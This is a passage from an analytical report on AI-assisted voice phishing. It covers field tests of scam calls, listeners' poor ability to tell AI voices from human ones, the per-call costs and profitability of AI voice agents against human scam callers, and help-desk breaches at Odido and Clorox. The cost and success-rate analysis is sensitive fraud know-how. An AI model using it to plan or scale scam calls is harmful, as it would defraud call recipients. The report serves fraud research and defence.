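Calls from the supposed pay office tricked 13 times as many people as calls from the supposed IRS. The displayed number may explain part of this gap, because the pay office calls had a local area code and these IRS calls had a Washington one. One IRS version did have a local area code, which allows a fairer comparison. It tricked 6 of 300 people, while a pay office version that also used a threat tricked 21 of 300. The ratio falls to 3.5, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand.

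The test suggests that the sender's relationship with the listener mattered more than whether the message offered money or threatened a loss. However, it cannot separate the effect of the sender from that of the rest of the story, since the IRS has no reason to call about a staff bonus.

After the calls, 27 people who had entered digits recorded a reason for not believing the message. Sixteen said that the IRS or the university would not make such a call. Only three mentioned the voice, two because of its Indian accent and one because it sounded synthetic. People who hung up at once did not get this question, so the answers could miss those put off by a robotic voice. But there is no sign earlier in the call that a robotic voice put people off. Twelve people pressed 1 to continue after the standard synthetic message, and nine did so after the same message in a human voice.

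The voice may still have mattered. The 95% interval for the difference between the human and synthetic voices runs from 0.7 percentage points in the synthetic voice's favour to 3.7 points in the human's. A 3.7-point difference would be large for a scam whose synthetic version tricked less than 1% of people. To detect the observed gap of 1.3 points reliably, the researchers would have needed about 1,150 phone numbers for each version instead of 300.

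The human voice was also only a recording, so the test left out whatever a live speaker's tone might add when a listener hesitates.

### What the displayed number contributed

The abstract of the Arizona paper lists spoofed caller ID, meaning a false number or name on the recipient's screen, as a key factor with a significant effect. The paper's own test of the caller's name supports this less strongly. The version that displayed "W-2 Administration" was the most successful of the ten, but chance could easily produce a gap of 31 people against 21.

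The abstract's claim fits the area code better. A toll-free number beat a Washington number 12 to 2, a result that narrowly passed the adjusted test. The comparison used only the IRS lawsuit story, so it doesn't show that a toll-free number would help a caller posing as a colleague.

The name test was probably too small as well, because reliably detecting a rise from 7% to 10.3% takes about 1,100 phone numbers per version. The researchers also had the university's telephone office add an invented contact to the internal directory, rather than imitating the number of someone the recipients knew. A call that appeared to come from a real manager might have worked much better.

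Three recipients said the call had convinced them partly because it came from a university number, although none of the numbers belonged to the university.

### Telling AI voices from human ones

If people could recognise an AI voice, a good story might not be enough to deceive them. Several experiments have tested whether they can by playing recordings to volunteers, and most found that people do only a little better than guessing.

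In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, 22 Americans heard 16 openings of scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long. The researchers used four scripts and had both AI and human speakers deliver each one calmly and urgently. Listeners correctly identified whether the speaker was AI or human 37.5% of the time. They could also answer "uncertain", which the researchers counted as wrong, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean they did worse than guessing. Someone who chose "uncertain" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would also score 37.5% on average. The result therefore suggests that listeners could not tell the voices apart.

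The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips and five of the eight human ones. The clips used only two human speakers and two AI voices, though, so the result may depend heavily on those four voices.

Listeners did somewhat better in other studies. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 native speakers of Spanish or Japanese with clips from audiobooks and interviews. They were right 59% of the time and did better in their own language. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, players of an online game recognised 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones. A detection program scored above 94.5% on the same task, so the recordings contained differences that people failed to hear or use.

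### Ability and suspicion

Two listeners with the same accuracy can judge voices very differently. Someone who calls every voice AI will catch every AI caller but will also mistake every human caller for AI. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates a listener's ability to tell two things apart (sensitivity) from their tendency to prefer one answer (bias).

Let $H$ be the share of AI voices that listeners call AI, and $F$ the share of human voices that they wrongly call AI. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, and bias, $c$, are then

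$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

A $d'$ of zero means listeners cannot tell the voices apart. With a $d'$ of 1 and no bias, they would be right about 69% of the time. A negative $c$ means they lean towards answering "AI", and a positive $c$ means they lean towards "human".

Heiding and colleagues found that listeners identified AI voices correctly 70.3% of the time, which sounds respectable. But they recognised the human voices as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time, depending on the recording. They therefore failed to accept most of the human callers as human. If every such failure was an answer of "AI", $F$ lies between 0.542 and 0.757. For the human voice that listeners recognised most often,

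$$d' = z(0.703) - z(0.542) = 0.53 - 0.11 = 0.42$$

For the person listeners least often recognised as human, $d'$ is 0.53 − 0.70 = −0.17, which means that they called this person AI more often than they did the actual AI voices. With equal numbers of AI and human voices, overall accuracy would be between 47% and 58%. Listeners labelled even Sesame, the AI voice they found hardest to detect, as AI 66.3% of the time, which is within the range for real people.

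The same research reports lower detection rates for AI voices: 54.4% among people who never used AI, 51.2% among those who used it often, and 46.1% among frequent users of voice assistants. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 70.3% detection rate. They may include responses to transcripts, for which accuracy was 53%, or to human voices. If the true detection rate for AI voices was near 50%, $d'$ would be between about −0.1 and −0.7, and listeners would have shown no useful ability to tell AI voices from human ones.

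Similar calculations for two other experiments show how much bias can vary. In one, a 2025 study from Queen Mary University of London, people judged voice clones to be human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

| Experiment | AI voices called AI | Human voices called AI | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Bias ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 71% | 36% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
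| Queen Mary | 42% | 38% | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| Heiding and colleagues, most recognised human | 70% | 54% | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Heiding and colleagues, least recognised human | 70% | 76% | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The figures are approximate because they pool everyone's answers and assume a simple choice between two labels. Still, the Queen Mary listeners caught far fewer AI voices than Heiding's participants did, though they were not clearly worse at telling AI voices from human ones. They were more inclined to believe a voice was human. Heiding's participants heard mostly scam calls, which may have made them suspicious of every caller.

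People may also be growing more suspicious. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people detected about the same share of fakes as in 2021 but recognised less of the real speech as real. Greater suspicion alone should have led them to catch more fakes too, so the fakes probably became more convincing as well.

Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* describes listeners who became less likely to mistake Scottish-sounding AI voices for people after a warning, but no better at telling AI voices from human ones. This extra suspicion may still prevent some fraud, but people will also distrust more genuine callers, including their own bank or colleagues.

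### The cues people listen for

Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* explained their answers, and the researchers identified 315 mentions of particular cues in those explanations. They described typical mistakes but did not calculate how often each cue led to the right answer.

| Cue | Mentions | How listeners used it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler words, pauses, hesitations and stumbles | 98 | As signs of a human | The AI read from scripts with the same "uh" and "um" |
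| Breathing | 14 | As a sign of a human | Some AI clips included breathing sounds |
| Rhythm, speed and fluency | 86 | Steady speech seemed robotic | Some took a change of speed for human error, others for a software fault |
| Tone, clarity and distortion | 72 | Flat or very clear speech seemed artificial | Some human speakers sounded flat or "too flawless" |
| Emotion | 45 | Expressive speech seemed human | Listeners took expressive AI for human and restrained people for AI |

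Fillers and repetitions, the largest group of cues, could hardly have helped, because the researchers deliberately wrote the same ones into every script. We therefore can't learn from the experiment how useful these cues are against an AI caller that never says "um". But a criminal could add hesitations just as easily, so hearing them is little evidence that a caller is human, though their absence may expose a carelessly scripted AI.

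People in other countries listen for similar things. The Spanish and Japanese speakers relied on rhythm, intonation and breathing. In an earlier study by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, described by the magazine Nautilus, English speakers mentioned naturalness and breathing, while Mandarin speakers mentioned naturalness, cadence and pacing. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved accuracy by less than four percentage points, and replaying the clips did not help.

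Listeners also used the story to judge the voice. One participant decided a clip was AI because banks use automated systems for customer service. On the banking script, which produced some of the largest errors, 73% of listeners thought the calm AI version was human, and 68% thought the urgent human version was AI.

Recordings also lack cues that appear only in conversation, such as the delays ViKing's targets noticed, so people on a real call may detect an AI more easily than these studies suggest.

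### What the persuasiveness ratings can show

In Heiding and colleagues' survey, listeners' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of the caller's trustworthiness, human-likeness or emotional tone. This was true whether or not they thought the caller was AI. The researchers concluded that what a caller says and how they say it matter more than perfectly imitating a human voice.

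This finding is weakened by the fact that the same person rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply. If two people heard the same recording, a trusting listener might rate it five out of five for persuasiveness and agree to comply, while a wary one might rate it one and refuse. Persuasiveness would then predict compliance perfectly, even though the caller was the same. The ratings may therefore partly measure differences between listeners rather than callers. People may also decide whether to comply first, then rate the caller as persuasive because they agreed.

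One remedy is to have one group rate the recordings and a different group decide whether to comply. If the second group complied more often with the recordings that the first group found persuasive, the listeners' own character could not explain the link. But this would not show whether the voice or the story persuaded people, because a rating of persuasiveness covers both.

The survey gives better evidence about the story because it assigned listeners to stories at random. The MasterCard, Gmail and donation calls used the same five AI voices, yet the donation story drew far more agreement than the other two. Random assignment means that differences in the listeners' character cannot explain this gap. But the gap is in what people said they would do, and a donor may knowingly risk a small sum without believing the caller.

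People also rated AI callers lower on every measured quality when the callers told a scam story than when they had an ordinary conversation. The same was true of transcripts, so the words alone were enough to make people more suspicious.

A poor voice can also make a good story less convincing. In interviews that Heiding and colleagues held alongside the survey, several people said the sound of an AI caller made them suspicious, while the same conversation in writing seemed less artificial. There were only 12 interviews, so this finding is tentative.

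### How a stranger's voice can still help

The sound of an unfamiliar voice may affect trust even when it doesn't reveal who is calling. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and volume. Hyun found that business pitches on the television programme *Shark Tank* did better when the speaker's timbre resembled the investor's. People who sound alike may share other things, such as age or background, so the television data cannot prove that timbre caused the pitches' success. But in four experiments with advertisements, people also trusted a voice more if it resembled their own or sounded familiar.

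*Digital Lyrebirds* tested a more extreme case, in which an AI spoke in a clone of the listener's own voice. Participants in an investment game had to decide how far to trust an AI partner, and they trusted it significantly more when it used their cloned voice. Better audio strengthened this effect, which the researchers attributed partly to a feeling of similarity. They found no evidence that disclosing that the partner was AI reduced the effect.

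These results suggest that a stranger's voice may matter as well as the story. A criminal with a short recording of the target could, in principle, choose a voice that resembles the target's. But trusting a partner in a game or liking an advertisement is different from giving a password to an unexpected caller, and neither piece of research shows how much a similar voice would help a scam.

Other features of a voice may make little difference. In the political calls that Dolan describes, people changed their minds about as much whether the AI caller sounded male or female. The topic did matter, and people changed their minds more on defence spending than on aid to the poor. This gives some reason to doubt that the female voice's lead in Arizona, 10 people to 2, was a real effect, although changing someone's mind about public spending is not the same as tricking them.

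### When the listener knows the voice

A familiar voice helps people identify a caller. Most people don't know what their bank's representatives sound like, so a pleasant voice doesn't help them tell a real representative from a fraud. But someone with a sister knows her voice, and before voice cloning, few strangers could imitate it well.

Bayes' rule shows how much this evidence should count. It multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is from a genuine caller than from an impostor:

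$$\frac{P(\text{sister}\mid\text{voice})}{P(\text{impostor}\mid\text{voice})} = \frac{P(\text{sister})}{P(\text{impostor})} \times \frac{P(\text{voice}\mid\text{sister})}{P(\text{voice}\mid\text{impostor})}$$

Suppose someone calls from an unknown number about an emergency, and the story alone justifies only a 5% chance that the caller is really the listener's sister. Her voice would sound right in 95% of genuine calls. If only 1% of impostors could imitate it, hearing the voice should raise the probability to 83%. If cloning lets 20% of impostors sound right, the probability should rise only to 20%. A listener who still assumes that 1% of impostors can imitate the voice will be far too confident that the caller is their sister.

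A stranger posing as a bank employee is about as likely as a real employee to have any given normal-sounding voice (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so the voice is little help in telling them apart. The listener has to judge by the story, the displayed number and anything the caller seems to know.

The most direct study of familiar voices is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), from the German security research centre CISPA. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, the researchers cloned one person's voice and called the other from what appeared to be the first person's number. They describe the combination of cloned voice and familiar number as highly persuasive. Participants thought it would work especially well in a supposed family emergency, and they saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance.

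The study had only 14 participants and based its analysis on their accounts of the experience, so it does not establish a success rate. It also combined the familiar voice with the trusted number, so it does not show how much each contributed. Some participants might have believed a stranger calling from that number who gave an explanation, such as having borrowed the telephone, or a familiar voice calling from an unknown number.

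The cloned sister in Heiding's survey had a high compliance rate, but the voice was not that of the listeners' own sister, so they had to imagine recognising it. The rate mostly reflects the appeal of a relative in trouble and does not show how much a familiar voice adds. A clone of the listener's real sister might have had a much larger effect.

At work, the value of a cloned voice depends on whether the person who answers knows the real one. A help-desk agent at a company with 50,000 employees will rarely know how a particular employee sounds, so a generic voice may work as well as a clone. A finance worker who talks to the chief executive every week knows that voice, so a clone could remove an important reason to doubt the caller.

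### Experiments that would separate voice from story

Comparing an ordinary human caller with an AI agent changes two things at once: who chooses the words and who speaks them. An experiment could separate these by adding two mixed callers:

| | Human voice | Synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| **A person chooses the words** | Ordinary human caller | Person speaking through voice-changing software |
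| **A language model chooses the words** | Person reading the model's replies aloud | AI voice agent |

Both callers on the left should do better than those beside them if the voice matters, and the two rows should differ if the choice of words matters. Each kind of caller would also use two stories, such as a request from the company's own IT department and one from an outside supplier, so that the researchers could measure the effect of the story in the same calls. They would randomly assign employees to the eight combinations and count completed actions rather than collect ratings.

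The delay before each reply would have to be the same for every caller. Otherwise the person reading a model's words aloud would sound hesitant, and the experiment would partly measure the effect of the delay. The political calls used a simpler version of this design, in which software conducted the conversation and the researchers changed how the AI caller sounded.

Every call would contribute to all three comparisons. If a better voice raised compliance from 35% to 45%, the researchers would need about 745 answered calls in total to have an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for several calls by the same person. They would need about 3,000 to detect a 10-point difference between the voice's effect with one story and its effect with the other. That comparison would be worth the extra calls, since a good voice might matter only when the story is weak.

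Testing familiar voices would require a separate experiment with pairs of friends. One friend would lend their voice and phone number, and the other would have agreed earlier to research that might include unannounced calls. Each call would use a clone of either the friend's voice or the voice of a stranger of similar age and accent, and would show either the friend's number or an unknown one. This would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the number, which the CISPA study combined. To avoid frightening anyone with a false emergency, the caller could ask for something harmless, such as a code the researchers had texted.

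## What an AI call costs and how far it scales

A call by the AI voice agent ViKing cost about 39 cents in tests published in 2024, and a similar call probably costs about half that now. At those prices, a fraud against households can cover the cost of its calls if one phone number in every 1,000 to 2,000 leads to a payment of $136. The software is much cheaper than an American caller but not clearly cheaper than a badly paid or captive caller elsewhere. The price of a call hardly matters in an attack on a large company.

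### Profit per number dialled

The simple formula for expected profit, $pg - c$, treats success as a single step. In a real campaign, success requires three things: someone has to answer, that person has to comply, and the criminal has to turn their compliance into money. If $a$, $s$ and $r$ are the chances of each, and $g$ is the amount obtained, then

$$\text{profit per number dialled} = a\,s\,r\,g - a\,c - (1-a)\,u - b$$

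Here $c$ is the cost of an answered call, $u$ is the cost of an unanswered one, and $b$ is the average cost per call, answered or not, of replacing blocked telephone numbers.

Suppose 29% of people answer, as in the Chicago study of older adults, 10% of those who answer comply, and 10% of those who comply lose $136. The expected income is then 39 cents per number called. A criminal who assumed that everyone answers and that everyone who complies loses $136 would expect $13.60 per number.

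Unanswered calls reduce income much more than they add to costs. At ViKing's prices, a minute of telephone time cost about 1.5 cents, so a call that reaches voicemail costs little.

Phone numbers cost more per call if telephone companies block them early. ViKing's operators rented each US number for $1.15 a month, which Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) treat as negligible because it falls below a cent per call after 115 calls. But if a number is blocked after ten calls, the rent comes to 11.5 cents per call. Human callers have the same problem. In *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of volunteers who waste the time of technical-support scammers, one participant said that scam call centres constantly change their numbers. Even before a number is blocked, fewer people will answer if their phones label it as spam.

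### What ViKing's calls cost

ViKing's scam calls cost 38.5 cents each on average. The synthetic voice accounted for 27.7 cents, the language model for 6.5, the telephone line for 3.2 and speech recognition for 1.1. The cost per successful call, which is 38.5 cents divided by the success rate, ranged from $0.50 with unwarned volunteers to $1.16 with those given the strongest warning.

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that warnings could deter criminals by multiplying this cost by up to 2.32. An extra 66 cents is unlikely to deter anyone who expects to steal hundreds of dollars. The increase would matter only if few successful deceptions earned the criminals money.

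The cost per success is much higher at the success rates found outside role play. The table applies ViKing's cost of 38.5 cents to the Chicago and Arizona field tests. It also includes *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), in which example scam calls succeeded with 6.6% of participants, compared with 48.3% for phishing e-mails.

| Test | Success rate | Cost per success |
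|---|---|---|
| ViKing, no warning | 77% of volunteers | $0.50 |
| ViKing, strongest warning | 33% of volunteers | $1.16 |
| Example scam calls | 6.6% of responses | $5.80 |
| Chicago, gave four digits | About 5% of people contacted | $7.70 |
| Arizona, possibly tricked | 3.7% of numbers dialled | $10.40 |
| Arizona, said they were convinced | 1.2% of numbers dialled | $33 |

The last three figures are too high because they include the full price of calls that nobody answered. If 29% of people answer and each unanswered call uses a minute of telephone time, the average cost per number called falls from 38.5 cents to about 12 cents. The Chicago figure then becomes about $2.50, and the Arizona figures become $3.30 and $10.50. Early hang-ups would lower the cost further. An AI agent might persuade more or fewer people than Arizona's recorded messages did.

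### When a success brings in no money

A criminal gains nothing from a password or four digits of a Social Security number until he uses them. The victim may change the password first, or a bank may stop a fraudulent transfer. Little public evidence exists on how often either happens.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier e-mail study by Heiding's group, assumed that 2.35% of people who clicked a link would go on to lose money, a figure it had to take from legitimate marketing. Its low and high estimates were 0.6% and 7.9%. It also assumed, based on industry estimates, that each victim would lose $136.

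At Arizona's 3.7% success rate, the calls would cost about $141 per paying victim under the middle estimate, slightly more than the $136 obtained. They would cost $42 under the high estimate and about $550 under the low one. The same campaign could therefore make a large profit or a large loss, depending on a number that nobody has measured for telephone fraud.

Conversion rates from marketing may be too low for a telephone call, because someone who reads out a bank's security code has gone further than someone who clicks a link. The agent built by Fang and colleagues completed 36% of thefts when the victim cooperated. At that rate, the cost would fall to about $9 per paying victim. But that agent did not have to get the money past a suspicious bank or launder it.

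Victims may also lose more than $136. Abertay University cites the trade body UK Finance for an average loss of £595 per deepfake scam call, with some cases above £13,000. This average covers known incidents, and people may be more likely to report large losses.

### Heiding's estimate of profit per hour

Heiding and colleagues estimated that a human caller paid US wages would lose $27 per hour of calling. Calling with ElevenLabs, Gemini or Sesame would make between $1 and $3 an hour, while calling with Llama Full Duplex, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode or Play.AI would lose money.

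They also estimated that the calling system would take 260 hours to develop, which comes to $16,120 at a machine-learning engineer's wage of $62 an hour. Recovering that cost would take 226 days of continuous calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame.

These periods assume one conversation at a time, 24 hours a day. Gemini, for instance, would have to make about $2.38 an hour throughout those 282 days. If people answer only twelve hours a day, the periods double. But ViKing could already run many calls in parallel, and 100 lines calling around the clock would recover the development cost in two to seven days. The development cost is therefore a serious obstacle only for a small operation.

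The 260-hour estimate may also be out of date. The group's e-mail study used the same hours and wage, so the estimate appears to come from building an e-mail tool. *Voice phishing is AI fraud in real time*, an opinion piece by an AI researcher in the Financial Times, argues that building a convincing telephone system used to be laborious and no longer is. If development took 40 hours, it would cost $2,480, which a single line would recover in 35 to 101 days. Criminals who buy a finished kit avoid the development work.

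The hourly profit is the weaker part of the estimate. The e-mail study used the average US wage of $34.55 an hour. If the voice model uses it too, a loss of $27 an hour means the human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour. Fourteen conversations an hour would produce roughly that income if 16.5% of people complied, 2.35% of those paid, and each payer lost $136. The 16.5% is the survey's overall compliance rate, including the "unsure" answers.

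If AI callers bring in a similar amount, a 13% to 40% fall in income would eliminate their profit. Excluding the "unsure" answers could lower estimated income by that much, while larger thefts would raise it. The model therefore shows that AI calling is close to breaking even under its assumptions, but it doesn't establish that criminals are making $1 to $3 an hour.

### Callers who earn less than US wages

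Many scam callers do not earn US wages. Fortune (2026) reports that Philippine call-centre workers earn from about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of $2,866 in the United States. The table converts these to hourly wages using a month of 20 eight-hour days, with every caller assumed to bring in $7.50 an hour.

| Caller | Hourly wage | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average US employee | $34.55 | −$27 |
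| US call-centre worker | $17.90 | −$10.40 |
| Philippine call-centre worker, high end | $12.20 | −$4.70 |
| Average Russian worker | $5.47 | $2 |
| Philippine call-centre worker, low end | $1.50 | $6 |

In Heiding's model, human callers would be more profitable than the best AI system if they were paid less than about $4.50 an hour. This agrees with Heiding's remark about Philippine workers on $2 an hour. That wage is for legal work, however, and criminals may have to pay more to people who risk arrest.

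Some callers receive no real wage. According to Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring "AI models" to seal the deal* (2026), compounds in South-East Asia trap people and force many of them to become scammers. The operators still have to house, feed and guard these workers. If that costs less than $4.50 per working hour, captive labour also does better than the AI in this model.

The objection is weaker for e-mail. In the group's e-mail study, AI needed one minute to prepare a message, while a human expert needed thirty. Assuming the middle payment estimate and Russian wages, AI made $95 an hour and the human expert lost $2 an hour. On a telephone call, AI saves the caller's wage but does not make the conversation thirty times shorter.

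Even where wages are low, software could earn a gang more in total than human callers by running more calls at once. A gang that makes $6 an hour from each of 100 callers earns $600 an hour. Software running 1,000 calls at a profit of $1 an hour each earns $1,000, and the gang does not have to recruit, train or supervise 900 more people. AI could therefore appeal to a gang that can't find enough callers, even if each call is less profitable.

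### Prices in 2026

AI calls have become cheaper since the ViKing experiment. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), which describes spoken university exams, gives a price of 8 cents a minute for an ElevenLabs agent beyond the monthly allowance. The full cost of the exams, including grading by language models, was about 11 cents a minute. At these rates, plus ViKing's telephone charges, a 109-second call, the average for ViKing's scams, would cost 18 to 23 cents.

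Prices still differ greatly between systems. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which tested voice agents on simulated calls, divided each system's total cost by its number of successful calls. The two cheapest systems, both chains of separate programs, cost 22 and 26 cents per successful call. Three leading systems cost about 47 cents, and two OpenAI models that process sound directly cost $1.62 and $1.72.

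The prices are high partly because OpenAI and Google charge for the whole conversation so far each time their speech-to-speech models reply. If each exchange adds the same amount of audio, a call with ten replies is billed for 55 portions and a call with twenty is billed for 210. Doubling the length of a call nearly quadruples this part of the bill. This pricing favors short calls, such as a quick request for a code, over long conversations with hesitant victims.

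At 8 cents a minute, an hour of AI conversation costs $4.80, which is within the range of hourly wages in Philippine call centres. Hourly wages understate the cost of human conversation, because human callers are also paid while they wait for someone to answer. If a worker earns $1.50 an hour and spends half the time talking, each hour of conversation costs $3.

*The economics of replacing call center workers with AIs* assumes that the cost of running the models falls by 30% a year. At that rate, $4.80 would fall below $3 in about a year and four months, and below $1.50 in a little over three years. Telephone charges may not fall as quickly. A provider that closes criminals' accounts would also force them to use other systems, which may cost more.

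### Mass fraud and targeted calls

At the lower 2026 price, dialling a million numbers would cost about $62,000 if 29% of people answered. A fraud that takes $136 from each victim would need about 460 victims to cover that cost, or one in every 2,200 numbers dialled. At ViKing's original price, it would need about 900. A saving of a few cents per call can therefore make a mass campaign profitable.

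Criminals couldn't increase the number of calls without limit, because they would need a steady supply of telephone numbers and bank accounts that can receive stolen money. They would also run out of the most trusting people, and warnings would spread as more people received the same call. In a campaign of a million calls, the success rate may therefore be much higher in the first thousand than in the last thousand.

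The calculation is different for a call to a company's help desk, where one success can be worth millions. Group-IB, which sells security services, reports an average loss of about $600,000 per case from deepfake calls to financial institutions. More than 10% of the institutions in its survey had lost over $1 million in a single attack. These figures cover successful or at least serious attacks, so they do not show what an average attempt is worth.

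If a success brings in $600,000, raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $6,000 per call. An eight-hour day of preparation by someone earning $34.55 an hour costs $276. The attacker can therefore afford both the more persuasive caller and plenty of research.

A failed call to a company can also cost the attacker later chances of getting in, because staff may raise the alarm. Suppose those chances are worth $100,000 and 8% of failed calls end them. Each failure then costs $8,000 on average. Similarly, Heiding's group found in its e-mail study that full automation was generally the most profitable choice, but not necessarily for a single message to an important target.

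### Records that would show the real profit

Records from real campaigns could replace most of these assumptions. The police sometimes seize a gang's computers, and voice companies have logs from accounts they have closed for fraud. For each campaign, researchers would need the number of calls dialled and answered, the length and cost of the calls, how long each telephone number lasted, and whether a person or software was speaking. They would also need the gang's payroll and the cost of running its offices or compounds.

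The rest of the data would have to come from bank records, which could show how many victims tried to pay, how many transfers the banks stopped or recovered, and how much the criminals finally received. Matching these records to the call logs would give the missing conversion rates for AI callers and for human callers.

If about one number in 1,100 leads to a payment, researchers would need records of roughly 110,000 dialled numbers to estimate that rate to within 20%. Average income would be harder to estimate, because a single £13,000 theft brings in the same amount as 22 average ones. Seized records may also come disproportionately from careless gangs, so researchers should compare them with telephone company and bank records that include campaigns the police never stopped.

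## Who makes the calls in recorded attacks

The best evidence about the caller in a recent attack comes from the Dutch telecoms company Odido. A voice expert examined a recording and concluded that the speaker was a real person. In most other cases, nobody has shown publicly whether a person or software was talking, even when headlines mention AI. Criminals have tools for automated calls and have used cloned voices, but published counts are mostly based on what companies believe about the calls they received.

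### The Odido breach

In early February 2026 a Dutch-speaking man called Odido's customer service and said he was from its IT department. He said there was a problem, and that fixing it meant logging in to an internal system. According to the police account in rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026), he used so much internal terminology that the employee took him for a real colleague.

The caller directed the employee to a copy of Odido's login page. The employee entered a username and password, which went to the caller, and then a verification code, which got the criminals past the second security check. The caller said the problem was solved, the two thanked each other, and the call ended. On the recording, he tells the employee that there is nothing to worry about, according to *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026), from the Dutch television news programme Hart van Nederland.

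The theft took less than an hour. Odido blocked the account within that time, but the hackers had already downloaded the data, according to its chief executive, Tisha van Lammeren (NL Times, *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people’s data*, 2026). No alarm went off during the download. Later that day, Odido and an outside security firm examined the digital traces, and both concluded that the hackers had taken nothing. Two days after the theft, the criminal group ShinyHunters told Odido that it had the data.

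The group had records on 6.2 million people, including home addresses and bank account numbers. It demanded one million euros and published the data when Odido refused to pay.

A call the day before the successful one had made Odido suspicious, and the company had warned staff about possible fraud, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026). The article dates the successful call to 6 February, while Van Lammeren dates the download to 5 February. Both dates are within two days of ShinyHunters' message on 7 February.

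An attack can therefore succeed even after a failed call and a warning. Many people answer the telephone in a large customer service department, and the attacker needs only one who missed the warning or didn't connect it with a friendly caller posing as a colleague. The caller may also have learned some of the terms he used later from the earlier contact, though the police have not said so.

### How strong the evidence for a human caller is

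The police say that experts found no sign that the caller had distorted his voice or altered it with AI. IamExpat's *Odido breach* states the conclusion more strongly, saying that the voice was found to be genuinely human. Ordinary listeners are poor at telling human voices from AI ones, but an expert can replay a recording and analyse it with software. Neither report describes the experts' method or how often it is wrong.

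The police broadcast the voice on national television on 7 September, after the man had ignored a request in July to come forward. They hoped his family or friends would recognise him, and were confident enough to do this even though a cloned voice could have led them to an innocent person. ShinyHunters later called the man "our employee" and offered to pay for a lawyer. The group was mocking the police at the time, so its statement is only weak further evidence that the caller was human.

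Investigators have since arrested a 24-year-old man in Amsterdam and a Canadian man in Pennsylvania on suspicion of involvement with ShinyHunters, according to Hart van Nederland's *Hoofdverdachte hackersgroep ShinyHunters opgepakt* (2026). The article does not identify either man as the caller.

The voice evidence shows who spoke, but a language model could still have suggested what to say or helped to build the fake login page. Troy Hunt's description of the attack as "No AI" therefore goes further than the expert's finding, although nothing the police have released suggests that the caller needed such help. The police noted that he used English IT jargon, and IamExpat suggests that he may have worked in IT or known how help desks operate.

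### The calls to Clorox's help desk

Clorox's complaint against Cognizant describes calls that required much less preparation. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, a caller asked the help desk on 11 August 2023 to reset an employee's password for Okta, a service that manages logins. The agent asked the caller to connect to the company's private network first. In a transcript that Insurance Journal quotes, the caller answered, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offered to provide one.

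The complaint describes at least five calls:

| Calls | Account | What the agent reset |
|---|---|---|
| First | An employee | Okta and network passwords, then the Microsoft security check |
| Second | The same employee | The Microsoft security check again |
| Third | The same employee | Okta credentials again |
| Two later calls | An employee in IT security | Okta and Microsoft security checks |

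That day an agent also changed the phone number that received the first employee's security codes. The IT security employee's account then gave the hackers much wider access to the network. Clorox says it discovered them after three hours and had to take its systems offline, stop manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its losses at $380 million, including $49 million spent on repairing the damage. It has recovered $100 million from insurers.

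Clorox says its rules required agents to use an identity-checking tool or, if the tool was unavailable, to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. Agents were also supposed to e-mail the employee and the manager after a reset. According to the complaint, the agent did none of this.

The companies' financial interests affect how they describe the callers. Clorox wants Cognizant to pay for the attack, so it benefits from portraying a caller who needed no skill. Odido benefits from portraying skilled callers, because two Dutch regulators are investigating whether its security was adequate. Explaining why the company missed the theft, Van Lammeren said the hackers had "good techniques". Recordings are better evidence than either company's description, though Clorox chose which passages to include in its complaint.

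The Record's account of the complaint contains no allegation of AI use. The date also makes an AI voice agent unlikely, because the language model behind ViKing came out later that year. We can't calculate a success rate from the five calls, because they all went to one help desk and may reflect one lax practice, and we don't know how many other companies refused the same hackers.

### Google, Cisco and the British retailers

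Whittaker lists several other companies that hackers breached by telephone. A caller tricked a Google employee and gained access to a database of customer contact details that Google kept with the software company Salesforce. Hackers got into Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the telephone company RingCentral in similar ways. Whittaker's conclusion that the top groups do not use AI is based partly on what hackers have said. They know who makes their calls, but they could lie about it. This evidence concerns how the groups usually work, so it cannot rule out AI in a particular call.

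The 2025 attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods add little evidence about whether a person or an AI made the calls, because the official advice that followed was about help-desk checks.

### The campaigns of 2026

In August 2026 criminals telephoned hedge funds and private equity firms and tried to trick employees into giving them access. Randall reported the calls under a headline about AI, and an earlier story in the same publication had called them AI vishing (voice phishing). Randall cites no recording, analysis of the calls or statement from an investigator to show that AI was used.

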